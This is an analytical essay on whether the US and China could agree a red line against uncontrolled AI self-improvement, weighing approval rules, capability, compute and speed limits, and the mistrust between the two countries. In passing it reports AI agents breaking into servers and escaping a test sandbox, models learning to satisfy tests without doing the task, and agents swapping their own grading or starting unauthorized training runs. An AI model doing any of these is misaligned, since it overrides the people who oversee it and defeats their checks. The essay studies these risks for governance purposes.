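An earlier commentary on the same website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan, 2026), discussed in July the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face's servers. It treated loss of control as a serious risk, but also gave space to Yann LeCun, a prominent computer scientist who thinks such fears are exaggerated. It then blamed the American habit of letting the market lead. A few weeks later Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute,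 so neither country's way of governing AI had prevented such incidents.

### What Chinese developers want

Chinese developers speak of recursive self-improvement (RSI) as something to build. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. Tencent's chief AI scientist calls RSI "a very plain idea".

"Self-training" could mean that a model writes its own exercises and grades its own answers while people decide what it should learn and when to stop. Developers have used versions of this for years, and it can leave people with considerable control. The word "fully" suggests something more ambitious, in which the model also chooses the methods and judges the result. If Zhipu means that, and if nobody has to approve each round, its goal is what critics of uncontrolled self-improvement want to forbid. The phrase may also just be advertising,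 since a young company in a crowded market has good reason to promise very advanced technology.

The Tencent speaker, who finds the loop a plain idea, probably sees it as the next sensible step in engineering, much as programmers write programs to do the tedious part of their work. On this view, there is no particular moment when the process becomes dangerous, so there is no obvious place for a red line. The speaker may still care about safety.

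From such statements, jacquesthibs gets the impression that Chinese companies have begun to take artificial general intelligence seriously but not superintelligence. That would mean they expect AI that can do most of what people do, but not AI that far surpasses people, which would explain their calm. If self-improvement stops at roughly human ability, it produces many tireless researchers that companies can supervise more or less as they would supervise people. An intelligence explosion worries only those who think improvement continues past that point. But jacquesthibs adds that opinion can shift quickly, as it has begun to in the West.

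American companies want much the same thing. OpenAI has set a date for its automated researcher, which humans would supervise. But hundreds of employees of American companies have publicly asked their government to slow the companies down. No similar appeal seems to have come from employees of Zhipu or Tencent, and an employee in China would have fewer ways to make one and would risk more by doing so.

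### Where the concerns overlap

Both governments want people to stay in charge of AI, and both worry about agents that act on their own and do damage. Bessent's "uncontrollable autonomous AI agents" and the Chinese regulators' "operational loss of control" describe nearly the same event. Both governments also fear criminals with powerful models. Neither will accept a general slowdown, because each suspects that it would help the other.

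Each government tends to see the other's AI as the most dangerous. Chen warned of American models attacking Chinese networks while American officials were warning of Chinese models. The two governments still share an interest in preventing attacks, but this view makes a self-improvement loop at home look less threatening than one abroad. Beijing also worries about its political system in a way that Washington does not. Washington wants to keep its lead, a concern with no exact Chinese equivalent because China is behind and would first have to gain a lead.

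The two governments' positions on self-improvement overlap only a little. China has an official document about a leap in intelligence and a Party journal that describes agents as self-evolving. The United States has a bill from two legislators and a president who thinks superintelligence may be too super. Officials on either side could build on these, but neither government has told its companies that any kind of self-improvement is off limits, or even asked them to say when they begin.

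Cai favors cooperation between the two countries but expects little of it on anything close to "core model capability". Cai thinks they could work on shared testing methods, for example to check whether agents depart from human objectives during a task. Such tests would help show whether a self-improvement loop was going wrong, but the loop itself is core capability of the most valuable kind.

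## What would a red line on self-improvement have to say?

In March 2024, two months before the official talks in Geneva, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a red line that specifically covers self-improvement. They met in Beijing at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of unofficial talks among senior computer scientists and governance experts. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless it has "explicit human approval and assistance". The same condition applies to "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", so the rule covers a model that builds its successor as well as one that alters itself.

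Officials looking for a first draft would probably start with this text, because respected people in both countries have already signed it. But they would soon have to decide what counts as approval, which the scientists did not define.

### Who signed, and what came of it

The Safe AI Forum and the Beijing Academy of AI hosted the Beijing meeting, where the newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 signatories. According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, they included Hinton, Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists. The participants' page of the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* also lists Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

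None of them could make commitments for a government. But on the second day they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. That account comes from supporters of the dialogue, and officials can express enthusiasm at a meeting without promising anything. Still, the account shows that people in the Chinese government had seen a proposed limit on self-improvement before their delegation left for Geneva.

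The scientists also sketched how to enforce their red lines. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a line. Countries whose rules fell short of a common standard would lose access to global markets. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from a meeting in Venice that September, called for independent research on verification.

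The dialogue returned to China in July 2025 with a meeting in Shanghai. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* gives the meeting's subject as misalignment, meaning AI whose aims differ from the ones its makers intended. The Shanghai statement called for red lines that others can verify, based on both whether a system can do something forbidden and whether it tends to. The distinction matters for self-improvement because a model may be able to train a successor but never do so unless somebody asks.

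Two months later the Global Call for AI Red Lines took the idea to the United Nations. Its more than 200 prominent signatories, including Bengio, Russell and Zeng Yi, urged governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. One of its examples is AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation. This follows the Beijing line, except that the word "significantly" allows small improvements and the wording no longer requires human assistance, so a system could do all the work itself as long as somebody had authorised it. The deadline is now less than a month away, and governments have not agreed on such a list.

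The scientists have since turned to dangers that governments find easier to discuss. At their fifth meeting, in London, they signed a declaration on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

### The bills in Congress

American legislators have mostly proposed limits on what a system can do, regardless of who approves its use. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). An earlier summary from the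 sponsors covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which might include some models already on sale (Bernie Sanders's Senate office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

The bill addresses self-improvement through a list of six "precursor" traits. Reason reports that it would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of them, and that the first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is a system's ability to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

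Reason makes a fair point about that first trait. The sponsors said when they introduced the bill that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If they are right, the bill would outlaw models that leading companies use every day, even under close supervision. The sponsors may accept that, since they want a pause. A negotiator who wanted only to prevent an uncontrolled loop would find the trait far too broad.

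Casar's narrower version would cover only self-improvement. In November he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" could restrain it until people had better control of the situation, and that some Republicans might support it. But when asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill. Unless he writes a new definition, the narrower bill could prohibit nearly as much as the larger one. Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would similarly ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*.

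Even people who worry about AI disagree over how long a ban should last and whom it should bind. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, can see a case for a temporary pause, perhaps of several years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he calls a permanent ban by one country too much. The bill does direct the new Department of AI to work with the State Department on international agreements, and Sanders has urged Trump to discuss limits with Xi.

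### Watching first, stopping later

Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers who wrote about automated AI research in September, would start with gathering information. They want governments to place auditors inside the leading companies and require regular reports on how much of the research AI does, how fast AI is progressing, where the research money goes, and whether AI systems take part in high-stakes decisions about research. These reports would not prohibit anything, but a government that received them would at least know when supervised research was becoming unsupervised.

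They also want government officials to monitor the most consequential experiments and be able to shut them down, and companies to do automated research on networks with no outside connection. They would consider a speed limit on the growth of capabilities and, if necessary, international agreements to slow progress without any party falling behind. Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic are co-authors, so senior people at both companies have personally accepted the idea of outside supervision.

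Shared reporting rules could be easier to agree on than a ban, because the two governments could adopt them without deciding in advance where to stop. But they would have to decide later, when stopping might mean giving up much more and one of them might be winning.

### A ceiling measured by perplexity

OpenAI has since proposed a stopping point that companies could express as a number. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in November that Pachocki wanted the whole industry to use perplexity as its measure. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, wrote that companies should agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become and put safeguards in place before each increase.

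Perplexity comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. If the model gave a probability of *p* to the fragment that actually came next, its error on that fragment is −ln *p*. The average error over a long test text is called the loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely continuations.

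OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this code (a perplexity of 2.7), according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss had fallen to about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1). So a small numerical drop in loss separates an early chatbot from a system that can do original research. Under the plan proposed by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, companies would not cross the first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

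The measure is attractive because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what intelligence is, and it gives a result before the training that turns a model into a capable agent. OpenAI says it has tracked the score since at least 2019, so the company has a long record of what to expect at each score.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December, publishing the company's own figures and offering to work with OpenAI. His first objection is that the companies' scores are not comparable, because each company tests on its own private code. Tidy, repetitive code is easier to predict, so a company that writes such code would reach the limit sooner. Models also divide text into fragments of different lengths, which changes the average. A common test text would remove much of the problem, but it would have to stay secret, since a developer who had seen it could train on it. It's hard to think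 of anyone whom both OpenAI and Zhipu would trust to keep it secret.

Kaplan's other, more damaging objection is that perplexity misses whatever a model learns after pretraining, above all through reinforcement learning. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. If companies agreed to cap pretraining alone, they would put their effort into reinforcement learning instead, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting results, so the model can learn to satisfy a test without doing the task.

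Kaplan works for OpenAI's closest competitor, but the comparison of the two models doesn't depend on anyone's motives. It shows that two systems on the same side of the proposed line can have very different capabilities. The ceiling would also allow a company to run an entirely unsupervised self-improvement loop below the limit, while forbidding a carefully supervised project just above it. The ceiling might be worth repairing as a limit on how powerful AI becomes, but it is a poor limit on uncontrolled self-improvement because the score doesn't reflect who made the decisions.

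### The Beijing wording in four cases

The Beijing statement does address who decides, but its wording can be read strictly or loosely. On a strict reading, "explicit human approval" means that a person understands each change and agrees to it before it takes effect, and "assistance" means that people do a real part of the work. On a loose reading, a single approval from someone with authority is enough, and a company assists by supplying chips and electricity.

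First, suppose an engineer asks a model for new training code, reads it and accepts it. The AI is helping to improve its successor with human approval and assistance, so this is allowed on either reading. But suppose the model has written two thousand lines, and the engineer accepts it all after seeing only that the automatic tests pass. The approval is still explicit, but on the strict reading it no longer counts, because the engineer doesn't know what the code does. Practice at leading companies has been moving this way since reviewers became slower than the models. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that some observers see the use of AI in research as the start of a self-improvement loop, while others find it no stranger than replacing paper with a spreadsheet.

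Next, a team leaves its agents to run experiments overnight, and a person approves the results in the morning. By then the agents may have trained dozens of small models and one modified version of the model they run on. The Beijing text doesn't cover the small models, because it applies only to new systems "of similar or greater abilities". The modified version is a harder case if it is slightly better than the original, because an AI made it while nobody was supervising. On a strict reading that is a breach, but a loose reading would allow it because a person approved the result before anybody used it. Given how much work agents already do at OpenAI and Anthropic, a good deal of current research must look like this. A government that adopted the strict reading now would be ordering its own leading companies to stop that research.

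The third case should worry a drafter most. A research director signs a two-page plan on Monday, and the agents then design a successor, choose its training data, write the exercises, grade the answers and run the training for three months. On the loose reading, the signature counts as explicit approval and the company has not crossed the line, even if the agents replace the grading method on Thursday and the director never hears of it. Everything that makes self-improvement uncontrolled could happen under that approval. On the strict reading, the company crosses the line as soon as the agents make a choice the director has not examined, probably within minutes. No company is known to have built a frontier model this way, but the automated researchers that companies hope to build would make it possible.

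In the last case, a model retrains itself without anyone's approval. Both readings forbid this, and it is presumably what the scientists had in mind. But the wording also covers systems that nobody fears. A spam filter that updates itself every night from the messages people report is an AI system creating a new system of similar or greater ability without approval. Online shops adjust their recommendations in much the same way. On the loose reading, a company could also avoid the rule entirely by approving every future round of retraining in advance.

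So the strict reading prohibits spam filters and much of what the companies do now, while the loose one prohibits almost nothing that a determined company would want to do. The words "should be able to" add another difficulty. Taken literally, they forbid the ability rather than the act, which makes approval irrelevant. A model that could train a successor alone would break the rule even if nobody used it. Read this way, the Beijing text is close to the first trait in the Sanders-Casar bill, which is probably not what all 24 signatories intended.

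The sentence also has an AI system as its subject, although governments can promise only what they and their companies will do. Zeng, Guan and colleagues argue that red lines should constrain both advanced AI and "related AI actors". Because inspectors can't fine a model, an agreement between states must cover those actors.

### What approval would have to mean

Some researchers close to the dialogue saw the gap early. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Mindermann, McGurk and colleagues, 2025), written by a group that includes Western researchers and scientists from Fudan, Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Lab, states that the "criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear". It proposes four safeguards for companies. Among other things, developers should understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, even after AI has taken over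 the work. They should also be able to detect agents that misuse the company's compute, such as by starting unauthorized training runs, and quickly tell their own government about any catastrophic risk that emerges.

These three safeguards would apply once AI significantly automated or accelerated the work. Anthropic, at least, seems to have reached that point. The fourth, security strong enough to stop anyone from stealing the software, would apply once AI could rapidly improve to catastrophic abilities on its own. The first safeguard comes closest to an answer, because it tests whether people understand what matters without requiring them to read everything. It doesn't specify which details are critical to safety, but engineers could settle that more easily than diplomats could define "control".

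A usable rule would need at least a threshold, a list of steps that require approval, and some condition on the person who gives it. One version might read as follows:

> No company may start a training run above an agreed size, or let an AI system change the grading or monitoring of that run, until a named employee with the power to refuse has examined and approved a written plan. Any departure from the plan requires new approval.

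This handles the four cases somewhat better. The engineer can keep accepting code, and the agents can experiment all night as long as they stay below the agreed size. The research director's signature covers only what is in the plan, so Thursday's new grading method needs another signature. Spam filters are far too small for the rule to apply, and a large model that retrains itself clearly breaks it.

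It would still fail if the named employee had forty plans to approve in a week. A position paper, *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, tries to estimate how much output people would have to supervise if AI did the research, because the volume is a danger in itself. A drafter could limit how many plans one person may approve, or require that person to explain a plan to an outside examiner. A company could also avoid approval by splitting one large run into many that are too small to need it. Other fields have rules against this. Bank customers, for example, may not divide a large deposit to avoid a report. But such rules depend on someone seeing all the parts.

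### Conduct, capability, compute or speed

A rule about approval restricts conduct, but governments could instead limit what systems can do, how much compute goes into them, or how fast they improve. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions several of these options, including human control, monthly speed limits, and enforced pauses at set levels of capability, but does not compare them.

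| Limit on | Example | How clear it is | How a company could get round it | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | A person approves each large training run | Unclear until someone defines approval | Sign plans unread | Little at first, more as reviewers fall behind |
| Capability | The ban on "precursor" traits, or a perplexity ceiling | A score is exact, a trait is not | Choose an easy test, or add abilities after it | High, because supervised work stops too |
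| Compute | The pause at 10^25 operations | Very clear | Use more efficient methods or several smaller runs | High for the largest developers |
| Speed | A cap on progress per month | Poor, since nobody measures pace well | Hold back results and reveal them gradually | Low until progress accelerates |

Compute is the easiest of these to count. The Sanders-Casar bill would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly 400 trillion operations a second in training, so 10,000 of them would take about a month to reach that threshold. A company is unlikely to be mistaken about whether it has crossed it.

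A fixed compute limit would allow more capable models every year. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues estimate, then after 18 months, or four halvings, a training run just under the limit will produce what takes sixteen times as much compute today. The limit would have to fall continually to keep its effect. It would have to fall fastest during a software-based self-improvement loop, the situation it was meant to prevent, because such a loop works by getting more out of the same chips. A compute limit could delay the loop by reducing the number of experiments a company can run, but only if it covered all the chips the company uses for research and not just its largest training run.

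A speed limit would target an intelligence explosion most directly. It would let AI keep improving at about its present pace and take effect only if the pace jumped, so companies would give up little. But METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method. If the agreed maximum were 1.5, Anthropic's lawyers and its critics could each cite a reasonable calculation in their favor. An equal speed limit would also preserve the American lead, because a company that is catching up has to improve faster than the leader. A ceiling on capability, by contrast, would let Chinese companies catch up once the Americans had reached it.

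A limit on capability is the most tempting kind of red line because it would prevent uncontrolled self-improvement even if human supervision failed, which no rule about approval can do. But it would also be the hardest to live with, because a system that can do AI research can also do much other useful work, and a government that banned the ability would lose both. Companies would also have a strong reason to avoid finding out what their models could do.

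A limit on conduct fits uncontrolled self-improvement best, because lack of control is about how people and companies behave. It would also require the smallest sacrifice for now, and neither government would have to give up its best models to accept it. Its weakness is that a signature approving a plan doesn't show that anyone has read it. Drafters could partly make up for this by adding a compute threshold to decide which training runs need approval, and reports on the pace of progress that could show when approval may be turning into a formality. The threshold would need regular revision, and the two governments would have to trust the same technical body, or at least the same calculations, to revise it.

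## Why do mistrust and competition make a halt hard to agree?

Neither the US nor China will sign even a one-page deal on AI, such as a rule that a named person must approve each large training run, unless it expects the other to keep the deal and can live with its own position afterwards. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, nevertheless said on 12 September 2026 that a deal between Trump and Xi wouldn't be hard. "This is like a one-page document," he told *Fortune*, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026).

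Neither condition holds now. In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, published the week before Xi's visit to Washington, analysts warned that the two countries' race could drive humanity "off a cliff". The mistrust extends beyond the leaders. NCAFP (2026), a paper from the National Committee on American Foreign Policy, found in May that it "pervades both bureaucracies", whose officials would have to draft a limit and monitor it.

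### Chips for sale, chips for rent

In October 2022 the Biden administration began restricting China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It described the policy as "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few sensitive technologies. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University told Guancha.cn that the yard kept growing as Washington added more equipment, software and memory chips.

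Trump has both tightened and loosened limits on chip sales to China. In December 2025 he decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a capable chip but not Nvidia's best. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) reports that the terms limit China to half the amount sold to American customers and give the US government a quarter of the price. China has ordered few H200s. Bessent said in November that China was trying to build its own chips instead and was "probably many years behind", AsiaOne reported.

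Until last month, Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could often rent them abroad, and train models on them almost as easily as on chips at home. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that it knows will provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That many chips would need a little over a year to reach the 10^25 operations at which the Sanders-Casar bill would pause work on a model. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia,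 Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the US government suspects that chips sent there end up with Chinese users.

The latest US restriction on China's AI industry took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. This unusual arrangement may reflect Treasury Secretary Bessent's open disagreement with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about chip restrictions. The Treasury also prepares the AI dialogue with China, so Chinese negotiators are unlikely to treat the rule and the talks as unrelated. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China,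 said that America's best chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

Self-improvement makes this dispute harder to set aside. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, puts recursive self-improvement at the centre of the American debate over technology controls. If AI may soon speed up its own development, the country with more compute has a better chance of getting there first, so officials who take the idea seriously have more reason to withhold chips. Sullivan and Tal Feldman argued in January that if superintelligence is achievable and China is racing towards it, Washington should tighten the controls "to the limits of enforceability". The Brookings commentary replied that AI had reached a plateau and the controls could loosen, but after this year's progress that premise no longer holds. Belief in recursive self-improvement might therefore lead Washington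 to seek a joint halt, but it also gives Washington a reason to tighten the restrictions that Beijing most resents.

### Copying, spying and hacking

The main American grievance is that China copies American models through distillation, in which a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the terms of service, and the competitor has paid for most of the research.

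On 8 September, the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American models, probably with their government's knowledge. China's commerce ministry replied that this practice, known as distillation, was standard in the industry and threatened to retaliate if Washington punished anyone for it. Two days later, Anthropic alleged that some Chinese laboratories had been routing users to Claude and keeping the exchanges as training data. It said some of those users were from China's armed forces and defence companies and had typed in weapons plans. The dispute was already straining the talks. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes how Bessent had suggested sanctions, Beijing had responded by alleging "AI hegemonism", and the distrust was spreading to AI security.

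If the American accusation is right, it somewhat weakens the American argument against restraint, because a laboratory that learns from its rival's models will slow down, at least in part, when the rival does. But the accusation also makes any agreement that involves openness much harder to win support for in Washington. An official who believes China is stealing models won't want Chinese specialists near the laboratories that build them.

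Each government also fears cyberattacks by people using the other country's models. Chen Yixin warned in his September essay that "certain countries" could use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons. American officials allege that China sends spies to the unofficial talks. There have also been spying allegations involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a Chinese national, though Bessent said the presidents did not discuss the subject in Shenzhen.

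### What each side thinks the talks are for

*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes Sullivan as saying that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". It also reports that the Chinese delegation in Geneva dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned the discussion to export controls.

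Part of the suspicion comes from how the Cold War ended. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts a recent conversation in Beijing. An American pointed out that Washington and Moscow had needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," a Chinese counterpart replied. McGuire writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

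Recent events have given Beijing reason to mistrust American proposals for a slowdown. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a global slowdown in September, his essay also urged Washington to block sales of chip-making equipment to China and to crack down on distillation, smuggling and the renting of chips abroad. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that Global Times called the essay "packed with containment provisions". Trump rejected the slowdown, and two months later his administration restricted the renting of chips. Amodei may well have meant both parts of his proposal sincerely, but Washington has so far adopted only the part that hurts China, as a mistrustful Chinese reader would have expected.

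American officials also suspect China's motives. Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy at Biden's National Security Council, thinks Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. His evidence is the Geneva talks, where he recalls American technical experts explaining shared risks to Chinese diplomats who complained about chips. NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish think tank, goes further and argues that China wants arms control on AI because it is behind and intends to cheat. On this view, an AI treaty would bind only the United States, because American courts would enforce it against American companies while the Communist Party would block enforcement in China.

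An American company that broke the rules would have to worry about prosecutors, reporters and its own employees. Several employees of American AI companies have resigned or spoken out over safety. A Chinese company has less to fear from prosecution, the press and its staff if the Party wants it to go ahead. But American courts don't stop a president from abandoning an agreement. Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and the Geneva channel on AI did not continue after the change of president in 2025. Beijing can reasonably question whether the United States would keep an agreement after the next election.

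McGuire's theory that Chinese negotiators only come to the talks for chips is also becoming easier to test. China has often asked for looser chip controls as a condition of talking about AI. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, an adviser to the Chinese government now thinks it may drop that condition, because Chinese laboratories have released so many impressive models since April. If the negotiators stop asking for chips and keep coming to the meetings, the theory will be harder to defend.

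For now, caution looks sensible to both governments. China-US Focus describes a common Chinese view that formal cooperation on sensitive technology carries more risk than benefit when distrust is this deep. McGuire thinks only much stronger American pressure or a shock like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which China never went through, would change the Chinese government's mind. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan, thinks concrete joint steps "might also need some accident or crisis".

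### Calls that nobody took

Even a good agreement would produce alarms, some of them false, and the two governments would need to reach each other quickly, which they have often failed to do in past crises. In May 1999, a year after they agreed on a hotline between their presidents, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. President Bill Clinton tried to phone Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang didn't take a call for about a week. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan, and American officials spent hours trying to find someone in Beijing who would answer.

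The two militaries opened their own telephone link in 2008, but China has not always answered US calls. Kurt Campbell, Biden's chief adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that the couple of times Washington had used its hotlines to China, they had rung for hours in an empty room. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled several military dialogues, and American officials said Chinese commanders were not returning the Pentagon's calls. In February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call about the balloon, and Beijing said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for it.

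American officials tend to see a hotline as safety equipment, which people should use most when relations are worst. Chinese officials have treated taking a call as a political gesture that the other side has to earn. Some also argue that a reliable hotline would encourage the Americans to take more risks near China's coast. An unanswered call isn't always a snub, though, because a Chinese officer may have no authority to say anything until the leadership has decided on its position.

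The lines have sometimes worked. General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American officer, reached his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and again in January 2021 to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. But no emergency had yet happened. An AI incident would be more like the 1999 Belgrade embassy bombing or the 2001 Hainan plane collision, with damage already done and one side to blame. The week's silence in 1999 did limited harm because the bombing was over, whereas an AI agent loose in a port's computers would still be running and could do more damage during such a silence.

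### How far behind China is

China is close behind the United States in models but far behind in compute. In the spring, McGuire put the gap in models at eight months. In October, Epoch AI estimated a gap of about six months in hacking ability. On 3 December, Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models that anyone can buy. His comparison leaves out models that American companies have built but not released, so the real gap is probably wider than three months.

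The compute gap is much bigger. China has about one seventh as much computing power as the United States, according to an estimate in *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. McGuire expects Chinese factories to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power this year as American firms. These figures are compatible because much of China's compute comes from foreign chips that its companies have bought, rented or smuggled. Epoch AI found in November that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

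A follower can keep up with much less compute because it knows which methods worked, doesn't have to repeat the leader's failed experiments, and can copy some of the leader's results through distillation. This advantage might not last through a self-improvement loop. If a company's AI researchers made discoveries much faster than anyone could copy them, and the company kept its new models to itself, a rival with one seventh of the chips could fall behind very quickly. If one company reached ten times today's pace of research six months before its competitor, it would make five years of progress at today's pace before the competitor reached the same speed.

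Washington is very afraid of losing a lead of a few months. Trump said in July that whoever wins the AI race is "probably going to win, period" (Greminger, 2026, *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*). Part of the American technology industry believes that the first country to build a self-improving model will gain an enormous strategic advantage, according to *US, China and artificial intelligence*, 1news.az's summary of an article in *The Economist*. For someone who believes this, the worst time to pause would be just before building such a model, particularly if a rival three months behind might not stop.

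The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American export controls partly to this belief and regards it as a mistake. Chinese experts mostly reject it too. According to the *Economist* summary, they tend to see AI as "more like nuclear energy than nuclear weapons", a source of growth that many countries can use. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), a Global Times article, cites experts who object to the "winner-takes-all lens". If China's leaders agree, they have less to gain from winning a race and should find a limit easier to accept. But Chinese laboratories are as intent as American ones on building superintelligence, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in playing down the importance of being ahead.

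China fears that a halt would freeze it in second place. A rule that applied equally to both countries would leave the United States with better models and seven times the compute, and that advantage would matter again when the rule ended. China objected to a similar offer in 1963, when it denounced the Partial Test Ban Treaty as an attempt by the existing nuclear powers to keep their monopoly. It tested its first bomb in the atmosphere the following year. McGuire considers China "extremely unlikely" to accept anything that seriously constrains its ability to close the gap.

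### A toy game

A simple game shows how these fears interact. Two countries each choose whether to race towards uncontrolled self-improvement or hold back, without seeing the other's choice. The game's numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

- A country that races alone and wins gets 10.
- If both hold back, each gets 4.
- If both race, each gets 2.
- A country that holds back while the other races gets −4.
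- If anyone races, there is a probability *p* of a disaster, which replaces these payoffs with −100 for both.

Suppose first that the rival is holding back. Racing then brings 10 if all goes well and −100 if it doesn't, an average of

10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*.

Holding back guarantees a payoff of 4. Racing is better only if 10 − 110*p* is greater than 4, that is, if *p* is below 6/110, or about 5.5%.

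Now suppose the rival is racing. A country that joins in can expect 2(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, and one that holds back can expect −4(1 − *p*) − 100*p*. The risk of disaster is the same in both cases, because the rival has already created it. Racing is better by 6(1 − *p*), which is positive unless disaster is certain. So a country does better by joining the race, even if both countries think it will probably end in catastrophe.

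Below 5.5%, each country does better by racing no matter what the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. Above 5.5%, both holding back and both racing are stable outcomes, because neither country gains by switching alone. Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

In the game, holding back is the better choice for a country if it thinks the probability *q* that its rival will hold back is greater than 6(1 − *p*) / 104*p*.

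| Chance of disaster if anyone races | Racing against a restrained rival | Both hold back | Both race | Holding back against a racing rival | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.8 | 4 | 0.0 | −5.9 | No confidence is enough |
| 6% | 3.4 | 4 | −4.1 | −9.8 | 90% |
| 10% | −1.0 | 4 | −8.2 | −13.6 | 52% |
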